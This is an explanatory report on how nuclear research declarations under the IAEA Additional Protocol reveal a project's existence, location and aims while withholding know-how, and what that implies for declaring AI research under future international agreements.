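# Declaring research without disclosing know-how in nuclear and AI agreements

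## What does it mean to declare research, and what can a declaration give away?

A research declaration is a formal statement by a state or a developer to a verifying body that certain research is taking place. Since the late 1990s, states have declared parts of their nuclear research to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. An international agreement that restricted some kinds of work on artificial intelligence (AI) could well need such declarations too.

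A verifier wants a declaration to show that the research exists, since inspectors cannot ask about a programme they don't know about. The researcher may be willing to disclose that much but not the content, which can be a trade secret or a method that a third country would misuse. Nuclear declarations therefore give the location and a general description of the research, but leave out the technical results. This approach may be harder to apply to AI research, because a valuable idea about how to train a model can be short enough that even a general description reveals it.

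### From counting uranium to declaring research

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state reports its nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the reports. These agreements all follow a model text called INFCIRC/153. The negotiators of that text concentrated on material because they saw obtaining it as the main obstacle to a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy.

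Inspectors therefore went to agreed measuring points in facilities the state had declared. These inspections worked well for checking what safeguards specialists call correctness, meaning that everything on the state's list is accounted for. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of material under these agreements. The inspections were much less useful for checking completeness, meaning that the list leaves nothing out.

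Iraq showed that a state can declare part of a research site and hide weapons work in the rest. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and they found a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory, and where inspectors were already working. In other buildings there, which no inspector had visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs).

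Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it could legally keep much of the supporting work secret. Iraqi workshops machined magnet poles and ion sources for one enrichment method, and made and balanced spinning parts for another. Iraq had no duty to report this work because none of it involved nuclear material. It also didn't have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material first went in, when the building could be nearly finished.

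Rosenthal and colleagues argue that these activities were specialised enough to have pointed to a hidden programme if the IAEA had known about them. They are judging with hindsight, and their own account shows that reporting rules were only part of the problem. Governments that were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases in the year before the war did not pass the evidence to the IAEA. A duty to declare would hardly have made Iraq honest, but it would have made an unreported rotor workshop a breach in itself. Once someone found the workshop, inspectors would have had grounds to act before any uranium arrived.

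North Korea made the issue more urgent soon afterwards. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign. Inspectors could test that statement by analyzing samples, and the results pointed to several campaigns.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, is a template for Additional Protocols, which add reporting duties and inspection rights to a state's safeguards agreement. The agency's Board of Governors approved it in May 1997, after member states had spent five years reviewing the safeguards system and a committee open to all of them had negotiated the text. A state that concludes an Additional Protocol must declare where certain nuclear research happens and give a "general description" of it, even where no nuclear material is involved. The preamble also restates the IAEA's duty to take every precaution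 to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

### Existence, place, aim and method

A declaration can reveal that research exists, where people do it, what it aims at, and how it works. These facts differ greatly in how useful they are to an inspector and to a rival.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a rotating tube, the rotor. Rosenthal and colleagues use rotor work as their example of research that normally comes long before any nuclear material is involved. A state that declares only that it has a rotor project already tells the IAEA something important, because rotors of this kind have few uses besides enrichment. If it adds the address, inspectors know which building to ask about, but so does anyone planning a theft or an air strike. If it adds the aim, such as making fuel for power reactors, inspectors can check whether that fits the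 rest of the country's programme and ask, for instance, why a country with no reactors wants to make fuel.

The method includes the material of a centrifuge's rotor, the thickness of the rotor's wall and the way its bearings handle vibration. An inspector checking whether a state is hiding an enrichment programme can usually do without these details, but they would be very valuable to a government trying to build its first centrifuge.

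A coarse declaration gives the place, organisation, broad subject and purpose of research, but withholds the know-how that would let someone else reproduce a result. Some know-how is recorded in drawings and reports, and some is tacit, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Making centrifuge rotors takes plenty of both, so someone who stole a drawing would still have to learn to make tubes that survive the speed. A one-paragraph summary of aims would help very little with that.

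Suppose an AI company has a project to reduce training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Its idea, invented here for illustration, is to have the model spend fewer operations on words that are easy to predict. Declaring that the project exists would do the company almost no harm, since every competitor will assume that it works on efficiency. Declaring the project's address would do some harm, mainly to physical security. The company could safely state the aim as "training language models with less computation", but a verifier would learn very little from that. Adding "by treating easy and hard words differently" would make the declaration more useful to the verifier, but it would also give away the idea.

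Such an idea is an algorithmic insight, meaning an idea about model design, training or use that yields more capability from the same computation. In the example, adding a single clause to a nearly empty description discloses the secret. A rival would still have to make the idea work, and tacit knowledge may protect the company there, as it protects the rotor-maker. How much it protects the company is an empirical question, and plenty of AI research can't be reduced to one sentence. But the example shows that stating the aim of AI research can come very close to disclosing the method, unlike in rotor work.

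Leakage is the information a declaration gives a rival beyond what the verifier needs. It depends on the reader as much as on the text. The same line about easy and hard words could redirect the work of a laboratory that had dismissed the trick, but would be worthless to one that tried it last year. A declaration can also leak information without describing a method. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has begun to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and says it publishes the figures "despite its competitive sensitivity". The scores do not describe a method, but a sudden improvement would show competitors that there is something to look for and roughly when OpenAI found it. The parallel is only partial, because OpenAI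 chose to publish these results without a verifier asking and has an interest in presenting its openness as a sacrifice. But it gives a reason for publishing that any verifier would recognise: it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation of why leakage matters so much to whether an agreement is possible. Two states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would save the cost of arming. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always let the other side in to inspect.

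In their model one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Arming costs *k* in each round and succeeds with probability λ. If the monitored state cheats, the watcher detects it with probability τ, which is low when the watcher has only spies and satellites and higher when the monitored state admits inspectors or reports on itself. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

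Here δ is the weight the states give to the next round. *G* is what successful arming would add for the cheat, compared with its position after being caught. *S* is the value the deal preserves by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the expected loss, because the cheat forfeits the reward if arming succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the watcher notices. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises when arming is quick or its effect would be decisive.

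However, inspectors who look for banned weapons also see bases, stocks and weak points, so a higher τ can improve the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race. Above some level of τ, the watcher does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. That level is a ceiling on τ, called the security requirement. If spies and satellites alone cannot reach the floor, a deal is possible only when the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only compliance, some level of it would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the model, then, agreements that need cooperative monitoring fail because it reveals more than compliance.

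Iraq reappears among their cases. Before 1991 inspectors had seen too little to detect its weapons programme, but afterwards the problem was that inspections could reveal too much. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. CIA officers had served in earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but no inspection thorough enough to satisfy it was safe for the regime.

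Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Countries agreed to limit battleships without inspections, since nobody can build a battleship unseen. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They turned to a narrower scheme that included a sensor at a missile factory, which would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

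By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The evidence is strongest on what officials feared, because it includes cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings. It is weaker on whether deals would have followed without those fears, because nobody can observe that. The cases concern weapons and sites, and research declarations come up only in a remark that voluntary reports may let readers infer things the reporting state did not disclose.

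The model still applies to research, but the problem is harder. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is severe when other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. At the missile factory, the banned missile and the secret missile were separate objects, so a sensor could register one and ignore the other. In research, the thing to be declared and the thing to be protected may be the same idea. The main choice left is how much detail to give, and a coarse declaration rests on the hope that some level of detail is enough to show compliance without giving away the know-how.

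Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complies. The IAEA comes fairly close to this. The remedy works only while both sides trust the third party, which is harder when an inspector could memorize the whole secret.

### AI agreements as of December 2026

Work on verifying AI agreements through hardware raises the same questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the task into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. These tasks correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. The researchers use "declared" to mean self-reported, and they warn that verification could itself expose the models, data and code that it has to protect.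 Their scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not cover a team testing a new idea on a handful of chips.

No known AI treaty requires its parties to declare AI research. Twenty-nine countries signed an AI treaty in July 2026, which establishes an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The closest recent text to a disclosure duty is a political declaration that nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in Paris on 9 November. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. This commitment covers finished or nearly finished systems, not research projects. Neither the United States nor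 China signed the declaration.

Those two governments have agreed to less in writing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December. In September, officials discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

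The accord in that headline commits the United States and nine partners to protect AI supply chains and to work together against the theft of AI technology. Its definition of sensitive technology includes the "knowledge" used to produce it, so the signatories would probably resist any declaration that revealed methods.

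## What does a state write in a nuclear research declaration?

When a state with an Additional Protocol declares a research project to the IAEA, it writes a general description of the project in a short paragraph and gives an exact address. States and the IAEA generally keep real declarations confidential, but the agency has published sample declarations for an imaginary country, and national regulators have published the forms and guides they use to collect the information. These samples show how much detail a general description contains.

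### Which research a state must declare

Article 2.a.(i) of the IAEA's model protocol requires a state to give the location and a general description of research that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. This includes research abroad. The article applies only to research without nuclear material, because states already report research with nuclear material under their safeguards agreements.

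Article 2.b.(i) covers private research in which the state plays no such part. The duty is weaker, since the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. It also covers only work inside the state's borders on enrichment, on reprocessing (recovering plutonium and uranium from used fuel), or on processing intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. These activities are the most closely tied to making material for a bomb. A private study of a new reactor core needs no declaration if the state is not involved.

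The state is often involved, though. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) count ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as involvement. A company that pays for its own experiments in a government laboratory therefore comes under the stronger duty.

Article 18.a defines this research as work specifically related to developing a process or system in one of seven areas: conversion of nuclear material, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (assemblies for studying chain reactions), reprocessing, and processing of the kinds of waste described above. It excludes theoretical and basic science, as well as research on medical, agricultural and hydrological applications, industrial uses of radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance.

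The IAEA suggests two questions to separate basic science from other research. Would the research have a direct application if it succeeded? Would that application contribute, at least in part, to developing one of the seven areas? If both answers are yes, the state should declare the work. For example, a state should declare a project that measures chemical reaction rates for a new reprocessing method, but not one that makes similar measurements to recover a medical isotope, even though the two projects might use the same equipment and differ only in purpose.

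A test based on purpose gives a state some room to call an awkward project basic science. The IAEA admits that its guidance can't cover every case and encourages states to ask when unsure. Under that guidance, states should declare feasibility studies and computer simulations, even if nobody builds anything. They should also declare research on safe operation, because the IAEA considers safety part of developing a process. For example, a state should declare work on instruments for controlling a reactor, but it can leave out work on a device that checks whether a power reactor's coolant pipes are sound, because that is maintenance.

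### The form and the seven elements

The IAEA first published guidelines in August 1997. On research, that edition mostly repeated the protocol's wording, and states found they needed more explanation. The 2004 edition added it, after a review that drew on several years of declarations.

The guidelines are advice, and only the protocol is legally binding. According to the IAEA, nearly all the states that had sent declarations before 2004 had followed the guidelines. This is evidence that states use the same format, but little evidence of how candid they are. The 2004 edition seems to be current. The IAEA's 2016 *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* still refers states to it for detailed instructions, and the agency's catalogue lists no revised version.

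A declaration is a table with columns for the entry number, a cross-reference, the fuel cycle stage, the location, the general description and any comments. The fuel cycle stage is one of the seven areas in Article 18.a. The cross-reference links an entry to related ones, such as the previous year's entry on the same project or the building's entry in the state's separate list of buildings at nuclear sites.

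The IAEA wants a state to name the organisation that does the work and give the address where the work happens, not a parent company's address. The address must be exact enough for the IAEA to see how the location relates to other declared locations, and to announce a visit without ambiguity about where inspectors will go. If an address is ambiguous, the state must add geographic coordinates. A project spread over several locations needs a separate entry for each.

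The general description is much looser. The state describes the work at the level of a programme or project, and in the IAEA's words, "details are not required or needed". The description should contain seven elements:

- the title of the activity;
- its project number, so that later declarations can refer to it;
- the state's connection to it;
- a brief description of the work, including who does what if several organisations share it;
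- its objectives, and how far the researchers have met them;
- the intended application, if the objectives don't make it obvious;
- any partner organisation in another state, with its location.

Of these elements, only the description, the objectives and the application concern the content of the research, and the IAEA does not ask for data, drawings or results under any of them. It also suggests that a state mention places where it may want managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing sensitive information.

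A state sends its first declaration within 180 days of its protocol entering into force, and then an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. The update mainly reports the status of projects. If a project stopped during the year, the state reports it one last time. If the update does not mention a project, the IAEA assumes that the old entry still holds.

Under this schedule, a project that starts in early January need not appear in an update until May of the following year, more than 16 months later. Article 2.a.(x) of the protocol can give earlier notice. It requires states to declare their general plans for the next ten years, including planned research, but only once the responsible authorities have approved them.

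### Ruritania's laser project

The IAEA's imaginary country, Ruritania, declares on 14 October 2001 that its Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, has begun to study whether lasers could enrich uranium. Different isotopes absorb slightly different colours of light, so a finely tuned laser can excite one isotope without exciting the others, which makes it possible to separate them. The University of Ruritania has developed such a technique for stable isotopes, and the laboratory wants to adapt it to uranium.

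The general description of the project's Phase I is about 75 words long. The table below shows what a reader can learn from each field of the entry and what is missing.

| Field | Ruritania's entry | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cycle stage | Enrichment of nuclear material | The work could lead to a way of making reactor fuel or bomb material | The level of enrichment and the scale Ruritania has in mind |
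| Location | Street address, nuclear site and building RA-18 | Where inspectors would go | The equipment in the building and the number of staff |
| Title and project number | RAPA Isotope Separation, Phase I; RA-01-12 | How to follow the project from year to year | Nothing that matters technically |
| Link to the state | Private funding, government laboratory | Why the state has to declare the project | The name of the funder |
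| Brief description | Feasibility of adapting a molecular laser method from stable isotopes to uranium | The family of technique and where it came from | The uranium compound, the laser wavelengths and the layout of the apparatus |
| Objectives and progress | Study the use of two commercial laser systems; just beginning, due by the end of 2003 | The project is at an early stage, and Ruritania hopes to use lasers it can buy | The makes and power of the lasers, and what would count as success |
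| Intended application | Uranium enrichment | The work has a nuclear purpose | What Ruritania would do with the enriched uranium |
| Foreign partners | None | Ruritania does not claim any foreign help | The suppliers of the lasers |

A rival laboratory could not use this entry to repeat the work. It would have to find the right wavelengths and build the apparatus itself. It also would not learn whether the method works, which Ruritania does not know yet.

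However, a rival would learn from the entry that a private funder thought a university's technique for stable isotopes was promising enough to try on uranium, and which university to approach. That could be a useful hint to a government that had not considered this route. The entry also names the family of technique, so even a coarse nuclear declaration reveals a little about the method.

Phase II has its own entry because it takes place at the laboratory's headquarters, where staff are to estimate the cost of enrichment and design test equipment for a laboratory. Again, the entry contains neither the estimates nor the design. Phase II is due to finish at the end of 2002, a year before Phase I is due to establish whether the idea is feasible. This may be an oversight in the sample, but an inspector could reasonably ask about it.

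Ruritania's update is dated 2 May 2002, less than seven months after the first declaration. It has no new entry for Phase I, so the IAEA would treat the old one as still valid. Ruritania updates Phase II in a single sentence, declaring that the laboratory has extended the work to December 2003 to assess the feasibility and cost of every commercially available laser system that might suit uranium enrichment.

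The update shows that the project is still active, has a later deadline and has widened its search beyond two systems. It doesn't give the reason, which could be that the first two systems disappointed the researchers or that the funder offered more money. It also leaves out cost figures, test results and whether the design of the test equipment is finished.

Under Ruritania's ten-year plan, the laboratory intends to test the method on a small scale between 2003 and 2006 if the current phases succeed. A reader who combines the entries can therefore follow the project from a paper study to planned hardware without seeing any of the science. The plan also lists new power reactors, which suggest but don't prove a civilian use for the enriched uranium.

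Most of the other samples give a similar level of detail. Under the weaker duty for private research, Ruritania declares that a company, Central Laser Research, is developing new lasers for a different enrichment method, which uses uranium vapour. The company wants to find the best frequencies for exciting the uranium, but the entry does not include any frequencies. In another entry, a university engineering school is designing an oven for baking pellets of reactor fuel. The objective is to meet "a variety of specified temperature control requirements", but the entry does not give the temperatures.

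One update includes a technical finding. A team writing software to simulate reactor fuel reports that it needs better measurements than anyone has made of how readily some isotopes of heavy elements absorb neutrons or split in a particular energy range. The sponsors have approved a separate study of the problem, and the main project will now last until 2006. The update shows a competitor exactly where the team is stuck. That's harmless in this case, because the team plans to consult the IAEA about the missing data anyway. But a progress report can reveal more than the original description, especially when researchers have to explain a delay.

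### How national authorities collect the information

A government has to get most of this information from laboratories and companies. In the United States, reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, which compiles the national declaration from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *§ 75.11 Locations* requires organisations that hold or seek an NRC licence to report the physical location and a general description of their research by 31 January each year. They must also explain any need to protect sensitive information by restricting inspectors' access.

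For research with government involvement, an organisation fills in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Form AP-3*. The form covers mostly the same information as the IAEA's seven elements, but has more tick boxes. For an enrichment project, the organisation ticks the method, such as laser, electromagnetic or plasma separation, and one of seven project levels, which include theoretical analysis, feasibility study, proof of concept and prototype. Ruritania's Phase I would need one tick for "laser" and another for "feasibility study".

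The American form is more precise than the IAEA's guidelines in several places. It has space for room numbers, start and end dates, and a contact at the government agency involved. The organisation also lists all its sponsors and collaborators, domestic and foreign, so it would have to include the unnamed private funder in Ruritania. The form is, if anything, less detailed about the research itself. The organisation briefly describes the work and its objective, but there is no separate field for how far the work has met that objective, and the project level gives only a rough idea of progress.

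Tick boxes help protect secrets because the person filling in the form cannot accidentally write too much. They also make entries easier to compare, but whoever designs the form has to know the categories in advance. The bureau could list the main enrichment methods because they were already well known, and it added a box for "other".

The reporting burden is small. In its *Report Handbook for Locations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about 129 organisations would have to report under the new rules, and that this would take them a total of 3,357 hours and cost $139,142 a year, or about 26 hours and $1,080 each. The bureau made this estimate before the rules took effect, and it covers reports on mining, manufacturing and trade as well as research.

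The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for somewhat fuller descriptions. As a nuclear-weapon state, the UK has agreed to declare only research linked to a state without nuclear weapons, but it declares this research whether or not it uses nuclear material. ONR's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations* (2025) require each entry to give the project's timescale and state whether the work involves nuclear material and, if so, roughly how much and of what type. Operators report by the end of February, and ONR combines their entries into a national declaration by 15 May. British law makes it an offence for ONR to disclose the information except in a few specified circumstances.

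ONR's guidance moves the IAEA's imaginary laser project to England. The laboratory now has a foreign partner and works with gram quantities of natural uranium, and its entry includes a warning that visits will require managed access. The quantity would not help a rival with the lasers, but it is useful to an inspector because a few grams fit a small experiment and would be far too little for a production plant.

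The British sample also contains a mistake. The first declaration reports that the laboratory finished its study of two laser systems at the end of 2021. In the update a year later, the same study has "just begun" and is due to finish at the end of 2022. ONR sends operators their previous entries to revise, so an outdated sentence can easily remain in a real declaration too. A reader with no access to the laboratory can still spot the contradiction because both entries include dates and a status.

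ONR also offers an example description of centrifuge research, for a project that develops a strong, stiff and chemically inert fibre material and makes high-speed rotors for enriching uranium. This reveals more than "rotor research" would, because it indicates a class of material. But anyone can already read in the model protocol's list of equipment that a rotor's material must be very strong for its weight. ONR's description does not identify the fibre or include instructions for making the rotor.

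## Why does the protocol ask only for a general description?

The negotiating record only indirectly supports the idea that negotiators kept research declarations general to stop sensitive knowledge from spreading. States did worry about centrifuge secrets, but they raised the matter when they discussed inspectors' visits. When they discussed research declarations, they argued mainly about private companies and hardly mentioned the level of detail.

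Rosenthal and colleagues reconstructed the talks from the IAEA's official meeting records, which show what each country said. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on an arms control law blog, finds their history credible because it reports the views of many states rather than one. The post was assessing a different part of the history, which supported its own position in a legal dispute, so its praise is mainly evidence that the method is reliable.

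### How the word "general" entered the text

The IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, wrote the first three drafts. In June 1996 the Board of Governors set up a committee to turn the third draft into a final text, and 61 states sent representatives to its first session in July, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). From October the committee's chairman wrote the drafts. The item on research without nuclear material changed as follows.

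| Text | What a state would give | Treatment of private research |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, Secretariat, December 1995 | "a description of the nature and location" | Same duty, as far as the state knows about the work |
| Draft 3, Secretariat, May 1996 | "a description, the status and location" | Same duty, but only for enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment |
| Draft 4, chairman, October 1996 | "a general description and location" | Separate, weaker duty for those three areas |
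| Adopted text, May 1997 | A general description and "information specifying the location" | As in Draft 4 |

None of these versions would have required results, data or methods. For workshops that make equipment such as centrifuge rotor tubes, the Secretariat's May 1996 draft required annual output and approximate capacity. The Secretariat asked for much less about research from the beginning, so the states did not have to cut the requirement down from a technical report to a paragraph. A good explanation has to account for both the Secretariat's modest first request and the word the chairman added.

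In their account of this item, Rosenthal and colleagues do not explain the word "general" or why "status" disappeared in the same draft. The volume containing that account deals with the major disputes. Rosenthal and colleagues also compiled a third volume, which reviews the protocol article by article and is more likely to contain a reason that nobody disputed.

The word seems to have been uncontroversial. The IAEA explains that the chairman's text offered alternative wordings where states still disagreed in October 1996, but Rosenthal and colleagues quote the research item without any. No state objected to the revised item in January 1997. The only exchange about it that Rosenthal and colleagues report from then was about its scope. The chairman agreed with the UK that the item covered all research linked to the state in any way.

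The addition of "general" may have been little more than an editorial change. A different item lets the IAEA ask about activities near a nuclear site that might be connected with it. In that item, too, "a description" in the May 1996 draft became "a general description" in the protocol the Board approved, and Rosenthal and colleagues describe the chairman's changes to the item as editorial. The item on future plans gained the same adjective. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, another Brookhaven paper, says the negotiation went quickly because it started from a fairly complete draft. With such a draft in hand, the committee had little reason to debate an adjective that no one objected to.

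The change also had less effect than the wording suggests. The word "status" was dropped from the treaty text, but the IAEA brought it back in its later guidelines by asking how far a project has met its objectives. The requirement to give a location also became more exact, which is useful to an agency that can send inspectors.

### Research that the state does not control

The main argument was about private research. At the Board's meeting in December 1995, Germany pointed out that much of the country's nuclear work was in the hands of "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science". Most of these activities needed no registration or licence. Germany wanted to know which information a state always had to supply and which it had to supply only if it had it.

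Japan made a similar point in June 1996, arguing that governments usually could not get such information from companies and could not guarantee that what they got was correct. It proposed that a state should only have to make all reasonable endeavours within its existing laws. Canada told the same meeting that it had difficulty providing information on research that did not involve nuclear material. After the committee's first session, Egypt and Slovakia each proposed dropping such research from the protocol.

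Older safeguards agreements had largely avoided this problem because governments regulate nuclear material closely. In many countries, no ministry would hear about a company studying rotor materials without any uranium. A strict duty to report all such work would have required new laws governing private laboratories. Belgium suggested making the reporting duties subject to each state's national laws. The Secretariat replied that this would let a state neutralise the protocol by legislation.

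Germany then proposed that states automatically report research in which the government was involved, but only make every reasonable effort to report private research, and only when the IAEA asked. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the paragraph with the weaker obligation. The chairman moved it there anyway in his October draft, but without Germany's condition that the IAEA ask first. Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and could create loopholes. The UK and the chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation, and the phrase stayed.

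Limits on state power over private firms are a well-documented reason for narrowing the duty to declare research. They explain why the protocol leaves out private work on reactor design or fuel fabrication, and why the duty is softer for private enrichment research. But they don't explain the level of detail, because a state gives the same general description for research in its own laboratories, where it could demand every notebook.

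The difficulty of checking what companies report may be an indirect reason for asking only for a general description. A ministry can pass on a company's short summary with more confidence than pages of technical claims that its officials can't check. But this connection is a later inference. Japan, which raised the problem of checking, asked for a softer duty rather than a shorter description.

For AI, the dispute over private research probably matters more than the word "general", because companies do most of the leading work. An AI agreement that copied the protocol's structure could leave much of that work under the weaker duty, depending on what counted as state involvement. IAEA guidance counts licensing, so a government that began to license AI projects might bring them under the stronger duty even if it funded none of the research.

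### The cost of detail and the protection of trade secrets

The most direct evidence about the level of detail is a paper, reproduced by Rosenthal and colleagues, that the Secretariat attached to its May 1996 draft. In it, the Secretariat explained that it wanted declarations to be comprehensive without burdening states with "excessive or irrelevant requests". The information would be "far from including all details" of a state's nuclear activities. The Secretariat considered this a reasonable balance between the benefits of more information and the cost of regularly providing and using it.

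IAEA staff have to read every entry and compare it with the others. The same paper explains that the agency wanted the research entries to show the direction of a country's nuclear programme and to help check whether the country's research, equipment-making and trade were consistent with one another. A title, an aim and an address provide much of what the agency needs for that comparison. If something did not fit, the agency could ask the state to explain.

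The paper discusses the whole declaration, of which research is only one part, and it came out five months before the chairman's text that included "general", so it can't show why he added the word. But it explains better than any of the other accounts why the Secretariat had asked for so little. The IAEA guidelines of 2004 also fit this explanation. They say that details are neither required nor "needed", which is at least partly a judgement about what inspectors can use.

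The Secretariat's paper acknowledged that states might regard some of the information as commercially or technically sensitive, but it proposed protecting the information after the agency received it rather than asking for less. Most of the debate likewise focused on protection. Japan warned in July 1996 that the agency would soon hold far more confidential information and asked for a proper mechanism to protect it. States later negotiated confidentiality rules, and in January 1997 Argentina had "technological" secrets added to the commercial and industrial ones in the preamble.

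In October 1996, Brazil noted how hard it would be to prosecute inspectors who revealed secrets after leaving the agency. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it tried to use this difficulty to limit what states would have to tell the IAEA. The chairman's draft with the word "general" came out later that month. The timing suggests a connection, but Rosenthal and colleagues don't draw one, and they don't report that Brazil was talking about research in particular.

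The preamble is evidence that states cared about trade secrets, and it is fair to infer that a general description was easier for them to accept. But the preamble's promise covers everything the agency learns, including production figures and what inspectors see on a visit, so it doesn't show that states chose this wording to protect trade secrets.

### Centrifuge secrets

The fear of spreading dangerous knowledge is also documented, but in a different debate, the committee's July 1996 discussion of managed access for inspectors' visits. The Secretariat's draft allowed managed access for safety and to protect commercial secrets. Germany wanted it to protect information that could help another country build a bomb as well. It cited an agreement from the late 1950s in which the United States, the UK, the Netherlands and Germany had undertaken to keep centrifuge technology secret, and called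 that agreement one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever.

Australia supported the addition, and the adopted article lists "proliferation sensitive information" among the things a state may protect. States had to ask for this because the Secretariat's own article on visits did not include it. If the Secretariat had requested only brief research entries to prevent the spread of knowledge, it would probably have included the same reason in that article.

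Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that managed access does not reduce what a state must declare. Germany could ask an inspector to stay behind a screen during a visit, but it could not use managed access to leave something out of a declaration. If the protocol had required a full technical description of research, Germany would have had to hand over the information it wanted to keep secret. As far as their account shows, Germany never raised this objection to the research item. The most likely reason is that everyone assumed a general description would contain no centrifuge secrets.

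If that is right, the wording met the need to protect knowledge without anyone having to argue for it. This claim is weaker than the common explanation, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to borrow the wording, because the negotiators do not appear to have worked out how much a description can contain before it helps a rival. They hardly needed to for centrifuges, but someone drafting an AI declaration would have to examine the question from scratch.

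### What the nuclear-weapon states left out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, the UK, France and China) to accept safeguards, so they could decide how much of the new protocol to adopt.

Many states without nuclear weapons urged the United States, the protocol's strongest supporter, to accept the same provisions voluntarily. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American protocol, says the United States agreed during the negotiations, subject to a National Security Exclusion, and calls its acceptance critical to achieving a strong text. The analysis gives the American side, but the other states' request is easy to understand because their companies did not want a burden that American competitors escaped.

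The exclusion allows the United States to decline to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to information about them. A research project can therefore be missing from the American declaration because it doesn't exist, falls outside the definition of relevant research, or because the government has excluded it. The IAEA can't tell from the declaration alone which reason applies.

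The UK also narrowed the duty by declaring only research done for, or in cooperation with, a state without nuclear weapons. If the foreign partner in ONR's sample laser project withdrew and the English laboratory carried on alone with the same lasers, the project would no longer belong in the declaration.

That limit is sensible for nuclear safeguards. The UK openly has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has no reason to search for a secret British bomb programme. But it does have reason to find out what a partner country might be learning in a British laboratory, and it can compare the British entry with the partner's own. The American exclusion does limited damage for the same reason. Both countries left out research that mattered little to what the IAEA was trying to find out.

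In an AI agreement, these omissions would affect the countries whose research matters most. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty would set its own duties, so their nuclear status would not exempt them, but they would enter the talks accustomed to nuclear safeguards that are voluntary for them. A limit like the British one would leave out research that an American or Chinese laboratory did alone, however advanced it was. An exclusion like the American one could leave out much of the field if a government came to treat its best AI research as a matter of national security.

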